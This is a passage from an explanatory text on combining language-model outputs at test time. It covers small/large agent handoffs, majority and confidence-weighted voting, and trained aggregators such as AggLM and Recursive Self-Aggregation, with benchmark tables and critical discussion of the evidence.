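| | Alone | Qwen first, switch at 30% | Qwen first, switch at 75% | Qwen last, switch at 30% | Qwen last, switch at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
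| GLM-5.3 | 61.1 ($3.16) | 62.8 ($2.93) | 53.1 ($1.87) | 61.1 ($0.56) | 62.8 ($2.07) |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5 ($4.73) | 62.0 ($4.45) | 50.4 ($2.52) | 69.9 ($1.11) | 76.1 ($3.34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 ($5.32) | 70.8 ($5.00) | 67.3 ($5.74) | 56.6 ($1.25) | 67.3 ($3.65) |

When Qwen went first, switching early saved only 6–7% compared with using the large model alone. Switching late saved more for GLM and Kimi but reduced accuracy. The savings were much larger when Qwen went last. Qwen solves only 29.2% of these tasks alone, but when it took over after the first 30% of GLM's run, it solved as many as GLM did.

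To find out what makes a handoff succeed, Li and colleagues looked at tasks that Qwen failed when it took over at one point but solved when it took over at the next. In one task, the agent had to fit peaks in a spectrum. After 30% of Sol's run, nobody had worked out the units of the horizontal axis, and Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong coordinates. By 45%, Sol had found and tested the conversion, and Qwen used it to finish the task. From such cases, Li and colleagues drew three signs that work is ready to hand over:

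- A substantial piece of the solution exists, such as a program that runs.
- Someone has run, tested or inspected it and learned something from the result, even if the test failed.
- The remaining work is narrow, such as a repair, a check or preparing the final output.

These signs are plausible, but the evidence is selective. Li and colleagues ran each handoff once, so some failures and successes may have been luck. They also don't report how often the same signs were present when a handoff failed.

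Simply asking the large model to hand over when it saw these signs didn't work. Kimi never handed over, and GLM did so on only 6 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. Sol always handed over, but the pair still cost $3.75 per task, compared with $5.32 for Sol alone, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.8%.

They therefore trained a separate detector, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, to judge after every step whether the work was ready to hand off. Each judgement usually takes about a third of a second. The training data came from 4,000 runs by five large models on 2,000 programming tasks. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read each run and marked the earliest step at which all three signs were present. It did not try a handoff at any of these steps, so the detector learned to recognize work that looks ready without any data on whether handoffs there succeed.

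The detector handed over after 27–41% of the large model's usual run on DeepSWE and after 56–69% on Terminal-Bench. In four comparisons, it scored 2.7 to 4.5 points higher than switching after a fixed number of steps, a difference of only three or four tasks each time. Scores also vary a lot between runs. For example, GLM alone, at the same reasoning effort, scored 61.1% in one set of DeepSWE results and 69.0% in another. As with TACIT-Switch, switching at roughly the right stage seems to matter more than choosing the exact step.

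### Do the savings hold up?

Across 11 pairs of models and both tests, AgentBaton cut costs by an average of 65.9% compared with using the large model alone. Six of the pairs used Qwen as the small model, which was counted as free because it can run on the user's own hardware. The other five used GPT-5.6 Luna, a paid service, and saved an average of 63.9%, so the pairs with the free model raised the overall average only slightly.

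But Luna alone solves 60.2% of the DeepSWE tasks for $0.40 each and 82.2% of the Terminal-Bench tasks for $0.07 each, which makes it far cheaper than any of the pairs in the next table.

| | DeepSWE, alone | DeepSWE, then Luna | Terminal-Bench, alone | Terminal-Bench, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 ($5.32) | 67.3 ($1.39) | 87.6 ($0.97) | 82.0 ($0.47) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.3 ($9.91) | 76.1 ($2.92) | 84.3 ($2.83) | 86.5 ($1.17) |
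| GLM-5.3 | 61.1 ($3.16) | 66.4 ($0.83) | 86.5 ($1.02) | 79.8 ($0.33) |
| Kimi K3 | 73.5 ($4.73) | 77.0 ($1.58) | 86.5 ($1.50) | 80.9 ($0.62) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.5 ($6.15) | 73.5 ($1.71) | 86.5 ($1.02) | 85.4 ($0.56) |

On DeepSWE, every pair beat Luna by 6 to 17 points, and four of the five also beat their large model, by 3.5 to 8.8 points. The gains over the large models are about as large as the difference between GLM's two scores, so each could be luck, but it would be surprising if all four were. On Terminal-Bench, three of the five pairs were no better than Luna alone and cost five to nine times as much. Luna already solves most of those tasks, so having a large model start them can add little.

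## When is a majority vote enough to combine parallel answers?

Parallel attempts require no handoffs. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, as with the five attempts at Aya's problem. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for language models under the name self-consistency.

In a majority vote, one model writes many reasoning traces for the same question, and a program picks the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues expected this to work because a hard problem usually has several correct ways to reach the right answer, while faulty traces are less likely to produce the same answer as each other. With 40 traces per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the school word problems in GSM8K, up from 56.5% with a single trace in which it always chose the most likely next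 token. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

### Plain votes, weighted votes and best-of-N

In a weighted vote, each trace t has a weight w_t, and the score of an answer a is

V(a) = Σ w_t, summed over the traces that end in a.

A majority vote gives every trace a weight of 1. It is technically a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half the votes. Best-of-N selection returns the answer from the highest-scoring of N traces, regardless of how many traces agree with it. The scores can come from the model's own token probabilities or from a separate model trained to recognize good attempts.

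Suppose a scorer rates the attempts at Aya's problem. The three that end in 204 get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the one that ends in 1,055 gets 0.2, and the one that ends in 180 gets 0.7. Best-of-N returns 180 because it has the highest single score, while a weighted vote returns 204 because its scores add up to 1.5. One overrated attempt therefore does less harm in a weighted vote if other attempts agree on a different answer.

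*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) compared a plain vote, a weighted vote and best-of-N on BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which an agent searches 100,000 web documents for a short factual answer. A trained value model estimated how likely each search was to succeed. The weighted vote did best, with 70.4%, while a single ordinary search scored 57.0%. Not all of this gain comes from voting, because the value model also chose between two candidate steps at every turn of each search.

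Voting only works if a program can tell which answers are the same. That is easy for a multiple-choice letter and fairly easy for a number or a name, although "204 minutes" and "3 hours 24 minutes" have to count as one answer. Voting fails for reports and technical instructions because no two attempts will match, and for most code because two correct fixes for a bug rarely have the same text. Best-of-N selection and aggregators still work for these tasks.

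### What a vote does to a single question

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote among an odd number n of attempts is right if more than half of them are, which has the probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With five votes and p = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five right attempts are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right with probability 0.683. With p = 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.317, which is lower than p because voting favors the more likely answer even when that answer is wrong.

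If each vote is independently correct with probability p, adding votes moves the chance of a correct majority toward 1 when p is above 0.5 and toward 0 when p is below 0.5. This can be slow. With p = 0.6, it takes about 65 votes to reach a 95% chance of a correct majority. With p = 0.52, it takes about 1,700.

Repeated attempts by one model at one question can reasonably be treated as independent, because no attempt has access to another. They all have the same p, and making more attempts doesn't change it.

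When more than one wrong answer is possible, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If p is again 0.4 but no two wrong attempts agree, two right attempts out of five are enough to win. The chance of getting at least two is 66%, whereas the vote was right only 32% of the time when there was a single wrong alternative.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that, with enough votes, the right answer wins if it is more likely than any single wrong one. In one of their two examples from a four-option fact-checking test, GPT-3.5 got a claim right 67% of the time, so a large vote will almost always be right. On the other claim, it chose the right option 34% of the time and one particular wrong option 56% of the time, so a large vote will almost always pick that wrong option.

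How often wrong answers agree depends on the test. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same question agreed 19% of the time on AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, and 74% of the time on GPQA Diamond, which has four. With the model's reasoning mode off, the figures fell to 10% and 61%.

A vote can therefore get some questions right when most attempts got them wrong, but not many. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected groups of eight attempts in which at most three were right. A majority vote still got between 16% and 30% of these questions right across ten tests.

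### Why more samples can hurt

A test usually mixes questions on which the right answer leads with questions on which a wrong one does. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.4 chance on the other half:

| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
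| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.644 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The easy questions gain quickly and then have nothing left to gain, while the hard ones keep losing. Chen and colleagues derive the best number of votes for cases of this kind, up to rounding:

K* = 2 log[ (α / (1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

where α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of being right on easy and hard ones. For the table, K* is 2.8, so three votes are best. If 80% of the questions were easy, the best number would be five.

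The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5. On 500 claims from the fact-checking test, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls went from 2 to 1,000. More calls raised accuracy on the easy claims and lowered it on the hard ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and tests with few options make it easier for one wrong answer to get the most votes.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how majority voting affected each question in GPQA Diamond, using 64 attempts per question. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This is possible because a question counts as harmed even if its chance only falls from 10% to zero, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. The average matters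 more to someone who needs one answer to each question, and by that measure voting helped a little.

A system that skipped the vote on the right questions could do better. With the best number of votes for each question, Qwen would have scored 48.6%, although Bahuguna estimates that the realistic ceiling is a few points lower. To try to get part of this gain, he had the system return the majority answer if at least six of the first eight attempts agreed, and otherwise go on to 64 votes. Qwen scored 36.8%, almost exactly the same as with 64 votes every time, but needed only 40 attempts per question on average. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness here, since even on the questions with the most agreement, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

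This failure isn't surprising. A large vote does harm when the leading answer is wrong, so a system that could predict the harm could also reject that answer.

### How much does a vote add for newer models?

The gain from a majority vote depends on how many questions a model sometimes gets wrong but answers correctly more often than it gives any one wrong answer. Many tests have few such questions for the strongest models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) had eight reasoning models answer questions from the American law school admission test five times each. The frontier models, which scored 93% to 99% with one attempt, gave the same answer all five times on 89–97% of the questions, so voting added almost nothing. Two small models that scored about 60% with one attempt gained 3.9 and 4.9 points from voting.

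Althoubi found something similar on MATH-500. Reasoning models that already scored about 95% gained 1.1 points from a vote among eight attempts, while models without reasoning gained 3.5. In both groups, the vote corrected about a quarter of the errors. It almost never produced a wrong answer to a question that the model usually got right.

Harder tests leave more room for voting to improve accuracy. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three open models on four mathematics contests and two of them on GPQA Diamond. A vote among 512 traces beat a single trace by 3 to 15 points in all 14 combinations of model and test. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) rose from 78.9% to 92.9%. But these gains take a lot of compute. Raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, or about four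 more problems out of 30, took 511 extra traces per question.

A vote among only a few attempts may not help. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote among three attempts roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on GPQA and by 0.2 points on Winogrande, a test of common sense. Drops of this size could be due to chance, or the most common answer may have been wrong on many questions.

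### Does it help to weight votes by confidence?

A majority vote gives well-reasoned and poorly reasoned traces equal weight. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried weighting each trace by its average token probability, but this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. The model had given nearly the same probability to right and wrong traces.

DeepConf, the method of Fu, Wang and colleagues, uses a different measure. The confidence of a token is

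C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely candidates for that token. This looks backwards, but if one candidate takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005 give a confidence of 2.65, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.80.

The next table shows accuracy in per cent with 512 traces. The weighted vote uses average confidence over the whole trace. The last column shows a weighted vote among only the 10% of traces (about 51) with the highest confidence over their final 2,048 tokens. "DeepSeek 8B" is a Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of R1.

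| | One trace | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| HMMT 2025, DeepSeek 8B | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-32B | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
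| GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek 8B | 62.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 72.5 |

Weighting alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points across the 14 combinations. An answer with 200 votes would need traces one and a half times as confident on average to overtake an answer with 300, and differences that large must be rare.

Discarding most of the traces has a much larger effect. It raised accuracy in 11 of the 14 combinations, by up to 14.3 points, and lowered it in three, by up to 4.0. Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to traces that were wrong but had high confidence. Each contest has only about 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% amounts to less than one problem, and the fall from 92.9% to 88.9% to about one. The figures are averages over 64 repetitions, but every repetition used the same problems. DeepSeek 8B's gain on HMMT,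 about four problems, is the most convincing.

Althoubi tested weighting more broadly, with seven methods, eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote did as well as the plain one in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest it was right 56.3% of the time. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one a rescue, and the reverse a regression. Rescues seem to have only slightly outnumbered regressions in Althoubi's tests. He used only eight attempts per question and didn't test filtering, so his results don't contradict DeepConf's best results.

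One of his findings also suggests why these weights are unreliable. In Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer itself was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. A reasoning model's trace has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability may only measure how strongly the trace implies that answer.

Scorers trained on right and wrong attempts look more promising. The value model in *KARL* was one. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) describes another, a small network that takes only the sequence of confidence values in a trace as input. With 128 traces per question from a 1.5B model, weighting votes by the network's scores gave modestly better results than a plain vote. But for each test, the network was trained on 600 questions with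 known answers, which may not be available for a new task.

### Stopping early

Confidence is more clearly useful for saving tokens. The faster version of DeepConf generates 16 complete traces and sets a threshold from the most confident 10%. It then cuts off any later trace whose confidence over a stretch of 2,048 tokens falls below the threshold, and stops generating traces once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On the four mathematics contests, this used 44–85% fewer tokens than a full vote among 512 traces, and accuracy changed by −0.9 to +7.8 points.

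Part of the saving comes from stopping when the traces agree, which also works without confidence scores. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes several rules that stop once the leading answer looks stable, and others that estimate how many traces are needed before generating any. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a statistical test for deciding when to stop. Such a test can show that the leading answer is very probably the one the model is most likely to give, but not that it is correct.

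### Voting on answers from a single trace

The votes can also come from a single trace. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) had a model write one trace, cut it at words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", and had the same model finish the problem from each cut. A trace with 20 pieces gives 20 answers, and the most common one becomes the final answer. In one example, the original trace ended in 50, but the most common answer was 96, which was correct.

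The tests covered seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest gains over the original trace's answer were 13.3 percentage points (four problems) on AIME 2024 and 10.0 (three problems) on AIME 2025. A few results were worse, by up to 6.7 points.

These comparisons favour the method because it writes a new continuation for every cut, while the baseline is a single trace. An ordinary vote using the same number of tokens would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't include one. Part of the gain may also come from the limit of 8,192 tokens per model call, which is too short for many AIME problems, as in SpecReason's tests. A continuation from late in the trace had another 8,192 tokens to finish a solution that the original trace could not.

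The votes also aren't independent, because every continuation that starts after an error has that error in its prefix. If the error comes early, most of the votes will include it, and five fresh attempts would probably be a better use of the tokens.

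## Can a model read many attempts and write a better answer?

An aggregator reads the reasoning as well as the answers, so it can sometimes be right when every attempt is wrong. Suppose there are only two attempts at Aya's problem, and both are wrong. One mixes up the units and answers 1,055. The other correctly finds that the walk takes 180 minutes but leaves out the coffee stop. A model that reads the second attempt could notice the omission, add the missing 24 minutes and answer 204.

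*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model combining parts of different attempts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read four attempts at finding the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1, then wrote a fifth. It took the method of factorizing 9! from one attempt and the observation that an even number can't end in 1 from another. Multiples of 5 can't either, which leaves divisors that are products of 3s and 7s. Of these, only 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, so the answer is 103.

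Aggregators can also side with a lone right attempt, or combine reports and programs that can't be put to a vote.

### Training a model to aggregate

Any language model can be prompted to act as an aggregator, but one that hasn't been trained for the task doesn't reliably beat a vote. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore trained an aggregator, AggLM, in *The Majority is not always right*. They started from Qwen3-1.7B and used the same model to write 128 solutions, in 16 sets of eight, to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems.

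AggLM's prompt contains the problem and one set of solutions, with a warning that "any, all, or none of these solutions are correct or complete". It also contains instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas into one final solution. The prompt includes only the write-up that follows each reasoning trace, because the traces would take up far too much space.

The training method is GRPO, which SplitReason also used. The aggregator writes eight final solutions for each set, and each earns 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept all the hard sets and varied the number of easy ones. These are the average scores over four contests (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025):

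| Easy sets per 100 hard ones | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.5 |
| 0 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 45.7 |
| 10 | 46.4 |
| 20 | 45.9 |
| 50 | 46.5 |
| 270 (all of them) | 43.0 |

Training on only hard sets, or on everything, gives an aggregator that is barely better or even slightly worse than a majority vote, which scores 42.4%. In GRPO, if all eight solutions for a set earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the aggregator learns nothing from that set. This probably happens on many hard sets because all eight solutions fail. On easy sets, the aggregator can earn the reward by copying the most common answer, so too many of them may strengthen that habit. Adding five easy sets per 100 hard ones produced most of the gain, and the proportion mattered little between 5 and 50.

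### How much better than a vote?

The next table shows accuracy in per cent with eight attempts by Qwen3-1.7B. The reward model that scores the attempts for best-of-N has 72 billion parameters.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Best-of-N with the reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
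| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| At least one attempt is right | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

AggLM beat the vote on every test, by an average of 4.1 points. That is five problems out of 120, or about a third of what a perfect selector would have gained over the vote. The gains were largest when the most common answer appeared in only a few of the eight attempts, and when most attempts agreed, AggLM did about as well as the vote.

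Extra training data doesn't explain the result. When Zhao and colleagues trained the original model to solve the same problems directly, its average score with one attempt rose only from 33.0% to 34.5%.

AggLM also worked when a stronger model wrote the attempts. With eight attempts by Qwen3-8B, it averaged 68.9%, compared with 65.3% for the vote. Most of that lead came from the two HMMT contests, especially HMMT 2024 (53.0% against 44.6%). On the two AIME tests, the lead was one percentage point or less.

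When Qwen3-1.7B wrote the attempts without reasoning first, AggLM averaged 19.9%, best-of-N 16.0% and the vote 12.4%. The same 1.7B model averages 33.0% with a single attempt if it is allowed to reason, so a fresh attempt with reasoning would have been the better choice here. AggLM also reasons before it answers, so part of its lead over best-of-N and the vote may come from working on the problem itself.

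### Does the aggregator choose an answer or create one?

In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained even smaller aggregators, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on sets of five attempts by a 7B model. The 3B aggregator averaged 56.1% over five mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for a single attempt, 49.7% for a vote and 53.0% for their best reward model, which had 7 billion parameters. Without training, a 3B aggregator scored 28.7%, far below the attempts it was reading. On attempts from Llama 3.1 8B, which the aggregator had not seen in training, its lead over the vote shrank from 6.5 to 2.5 points, and the reward model did slightly better than the aggregator.

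This aggregator almost always chose an existing answer. It scored 39.8% on a set of olympiad problems. In 34.9% of all cases it copied a right answer from one of the attempts, and in 4.9% it gave a right answer that the software hadn't found in any of them. When Qi and colleagues checked such answers by hand, they found most of them in the attempts, in a format the software couldn't read. On another 8.0% of problems, at least one attempt had the right answer but the aggregator missed it.

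The model also stopped reasoning during training. Its written explanations quickly shrank, often to a repetition of the instructions, and a version that gave only the answer did just slightly worse. The model seems to have learned a rule for selecting answers. This rule worked less well with 20 attempts than with a few, and Qi and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle to attend to so much text.

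AggLM writes about 3,000 tokens before it finishes, so it has more room to create something new. In one published example, the problem asks for a + b, where the area of a region is a√b. All eight attempts were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. AggLM calculated an area of 507√3, which gives 510. It wrote about the disagreement and the option of switching to 508, but kept 510, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues describe this as combining useful strategies from the attempts, though the model may just have solved the problem again. They don't report how often AggLM succeeds when every attempt is wrong.

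### Rewriting attempts in rounds

An aggregator can only read as many attempts as it can handle at once. Recursive Self-Aggregation, the method of Venkatraman and colleagues, gets around this limit by repeating the process on small groups:

1. The model writes N attempts at the problem.
2. The software draws K of them at random.
3. The model reads the problem and these K attempts, and writes an improved one.
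4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are N new attempts, which replace the old ones.
5. The whole process repeats until the model has written T populations. The software then returns one attempt from the last population, chosen at random.

If K is 1, the model revises each attempt separately, which is called self-refinement. The main tests used N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10, so the model wrote 160 attempts per problem. The next table compares this setup with other uses of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge.

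| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement, ten rounds | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote, 160 attempts | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| Four attempts, aggregated once | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

The clearest gain over voting is on HMMT, at nearly four problems out of 30. The gain on AIME is one or two problems. Voting was slightly better on SuperGPQA, where every attempt chooses from the same short list of answers. Voting has no score on LiveCodeBench, where the answers are programs.

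Raising K from 1 to 2 helped most, and raising it beyond 3 added little. More rounds helped on nearly every test. The population size N limits how high the share of right attempts can rise, because a larger population is more likely to include at least one right attempt. The share approaches that limit over the rounds, but takes longer in a large population, so a larger N needs more rounds or a larger K, and the largest populations did slightly worse on AIME.

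The ceiling barely moved on the two mathematics tests. On LiveCodeBench it fell by 6–8%, so some correct programs were lost. If the method often produced a correct answer from 16 wrong attempts, the ceiling would have risen, so it seems mostly to spread correct answers that the first population already contained.

The method also works with a stronger model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3%, although the model could read only summaries of its earlier reasoning.

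Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model worse at combining attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues used it to train their 4B model to solve problems alone. With Recursive Self-Aggregation, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on four of five tests. They trained a second copy with four attempts to combine added to half the prompts. This copy beat the first on every test and beat the untrained model on every test except AIME. It improved clearly at programming, although its training included no programming. *SPIRAL* (2026), another method that trains a model for aggregation, produced a model that was about as good as an ordinarily trained one under majority voting but substantially better under recursive aggregation.

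### Questions with no single short answer

In *KARL*, several search agents work on a question separately, and an aggregator reads only their final answers. The aggregator can also search, though it usually finishes in a few steps. On PMBench, a set of 57 questions about a company's internal notes, the aggregator read five answers and 23.7% of the time wrote one better than all of them.

The rate of improvement here is much higher than the mathematical results would suggest, probably because PMBench answers are easier to combine. A typical question asks which customers raised concerns about a product and what the concerns were. The score depends on how many of the expected facts an answer includes. If one search finds three customers and another finds two more, an answer that merges the lists scores higher than either, whereas combining two wrong proofs rarely gives a better one.

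Running 20 searches instead of one raised the score on PMBench from 35.7 to 49.0 and the average over all six of *KARL*'s tests from 58.9 to 68.1. Ten searches were enough to match Claude Opus 4.6, with an average of 67.5, and cost about a third less per question.

Voting isn't possible on most of these tests, so only the aggregator can be used. BrowseComp-Plus is the exception because its answers are short. There the aggregator reached 69.5% with 20 searches, just below the 70.4% from the weighted vote described in the previous section, a difference of about two questions out of 230. The vote also used a different version of the model and a value model to guide each search, so *KARL* doesn't show which way of combining answers is better.

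The attempts also have to differ from one another. *TRACE* (2026), a method for selecting among search attempts, beat a vote by only 0.7 points when the attempts came from a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning. Those attempts had an average overlap of 0.87, compared with 0.36 for attempts from the same model before that training.

### How often do aggregators just follow the majority?

A model that is given the full reasoning of each attempt may still just pick the most common answer. Wu and colleagues tested this on sets of eight attempts in which four to seven were right. They left the reasoning unchanged but swapped the final answers so that most attempts ended in a wrong one. A model that judged the reasoning should have lost little accuracy, but an untrained aggregator lost up to 52 points and one trained with reinforcement learning lost up to 64. Both had scored 80–90% on several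 tests before the swap, and often scored below 30% after it.

These models were small, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the trained one was Wu and colleagues' own version, not AggLM. AggLM's gains on sets with little agreement show that it does more than count answers. But high accuracy on sets where most attempts are right is very weak evidence that an aggregator reads the reasoning.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looks at questions on which the most common answer was wrong but a minority of attempts had the right one. On GSM8K, a language model acting as judge picked the right answer in only 6.7% of these minority cases. When the majority was right, the judge still gave a wrong answer 10.4% of the time. Cases where the majority is right are usually far more common, so this judge would have done worse than a plain vote.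 The paper's own method, which audits a tree built from the attempts, found the right answer in 65.4% of the minority cases and gave a wrong answer in 2.7% of the majority ones. On AMC problems, the judge picked the right answer in 72.7% of the minority cases, but the percentages suggest there were only about 11 of them.

One way to use this tendency is to improve the mix of attempts that the aggregator reads. *HeavySkill* (2026) generated 256 attempts per problem and compared four ways of choosing which to pass on. Choosing attempts that shared the most common answer worked best, and choosing the longest attempts worked worst. Choosing for diversity was no better than choosing at random. Selecting by the most common answer amounts to holding a vote first, so the aggregator would rarely be able to recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached.

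### Training on the attempts instead of reading them

Wu and colleagues propose a method called TTT-Consolidate. For each question, it trains the model on the attempts for about two seconds, then has the model answer with only the question in the prompt.

The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model. It adjusts them to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(R_(k,t) | Q, R_(k,1), …, R_(k,t−1))

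where Q is the question, R_(k,t) is token t of attempt k, and the sum runs over all tokens of all attempts. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the attempts, right and wrong alike. By itself it would mostly teach the model to repeat their mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore prepare the adapter beforehand on about 12,800 problems. In this preparation, the model first trains on a set of attempts and then has to reproduce a good solution by a frontier model. The adapter's starting values are adjusted through both stages, so that later training on a new set of attempts leads to a good solution.

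The next table shows average accuracy over ten tests, with eight attempts per question and the size of the aggregating model in the headings.

| | 1.7B, none right | 1.7B, at most three right | 4B, none right | 4B, at most three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
| Untrained aggregator | 13.0 | 25.8 | 19.6 | 34.9 |
| Aggregator trained with reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 22.0 | 14.2 | 33.0 |
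| TTT-Consolidate | 23.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 57.6 |

The gains are large, and they depend on combining the attempts during training. One adapter trained on all eight attempts reached 22.0% accuracy, compared with 11.7% for a vote among eight adapters each trained on a single attempt. In the answer-swapping test, TTT-Consolidate lost only 5 to 17 points.

But three things make the advantage look larger than it would be in ordinary use. These tests leave out sets in which most attempts are right, and voting does very well on those. The aggregator trained with reinforcement learning may be a weak baseline, since it did worse than the untrained one, whereas such training added 5 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. And when all eight attempts were wrong, the 1.7B model did better without them, averaging 28.5% on the same questions when it reasoned alone for up to 16,000 tokens.

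Wu and colleagues argue that ordinary aggregators are limited by their context, because they see the attempts only through the prompt, and models often make poor use of long prompts full of distracting material. This explanation is doubtful here. Eight attempts came to only about 6,200 tokens, which isn't long for a current model. When every attempt was wrong, an untrained aggregator scored 4.3% with two attempts in its prompt and 4.7% with 16. If length were the main problem, it should have done much better with two. These results fit at least as well with the habit of counting answers, since a model that looks for the most common answer will fail on these problems however short the prompt is.

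### Do the gains remain at equal cost?

An attempt by Qwen3-1.7B takes 10,000 to 11,000 tokens, while an aggregation by AggLM takes only 3,000 to 4,000. Having AggLM aggregate eight attempts therefore uses only slightly more tokens than taking a vote among them. On three of the four contests, this beat a vote among 16 attempts, which uses nearly twice as many tokens.

Recursive Self-Aggregation is harder to judge. The comparison with voting gave both methods 160 attempts, but for 144 of the recursive ones the model also had to read four earlier attempts. If all attempts are equally long, the model processes 16 + 144 × 5 = 736 attempts' worth of tokens, 4.6 times as many as voting. Models read faster than they write, so the difference in time would be smaller on busy hardware. But with enough hardware, all 160 attempts for the vote can run at once, while the ten recursive rounds have to run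 one after another.

Wu and colleagues compared several methods using roughly the same amount of computation, again on sets with few correct attempts. TTT-Consolidate scored 35.4%, the better of two reward models scored 29.1%, and a vote among 13 attempts scored 22.2%. Recursive aggregation scored only 17.9%, but it used eight attempts and two rounds, which gave the correct attempts little chance to spread.

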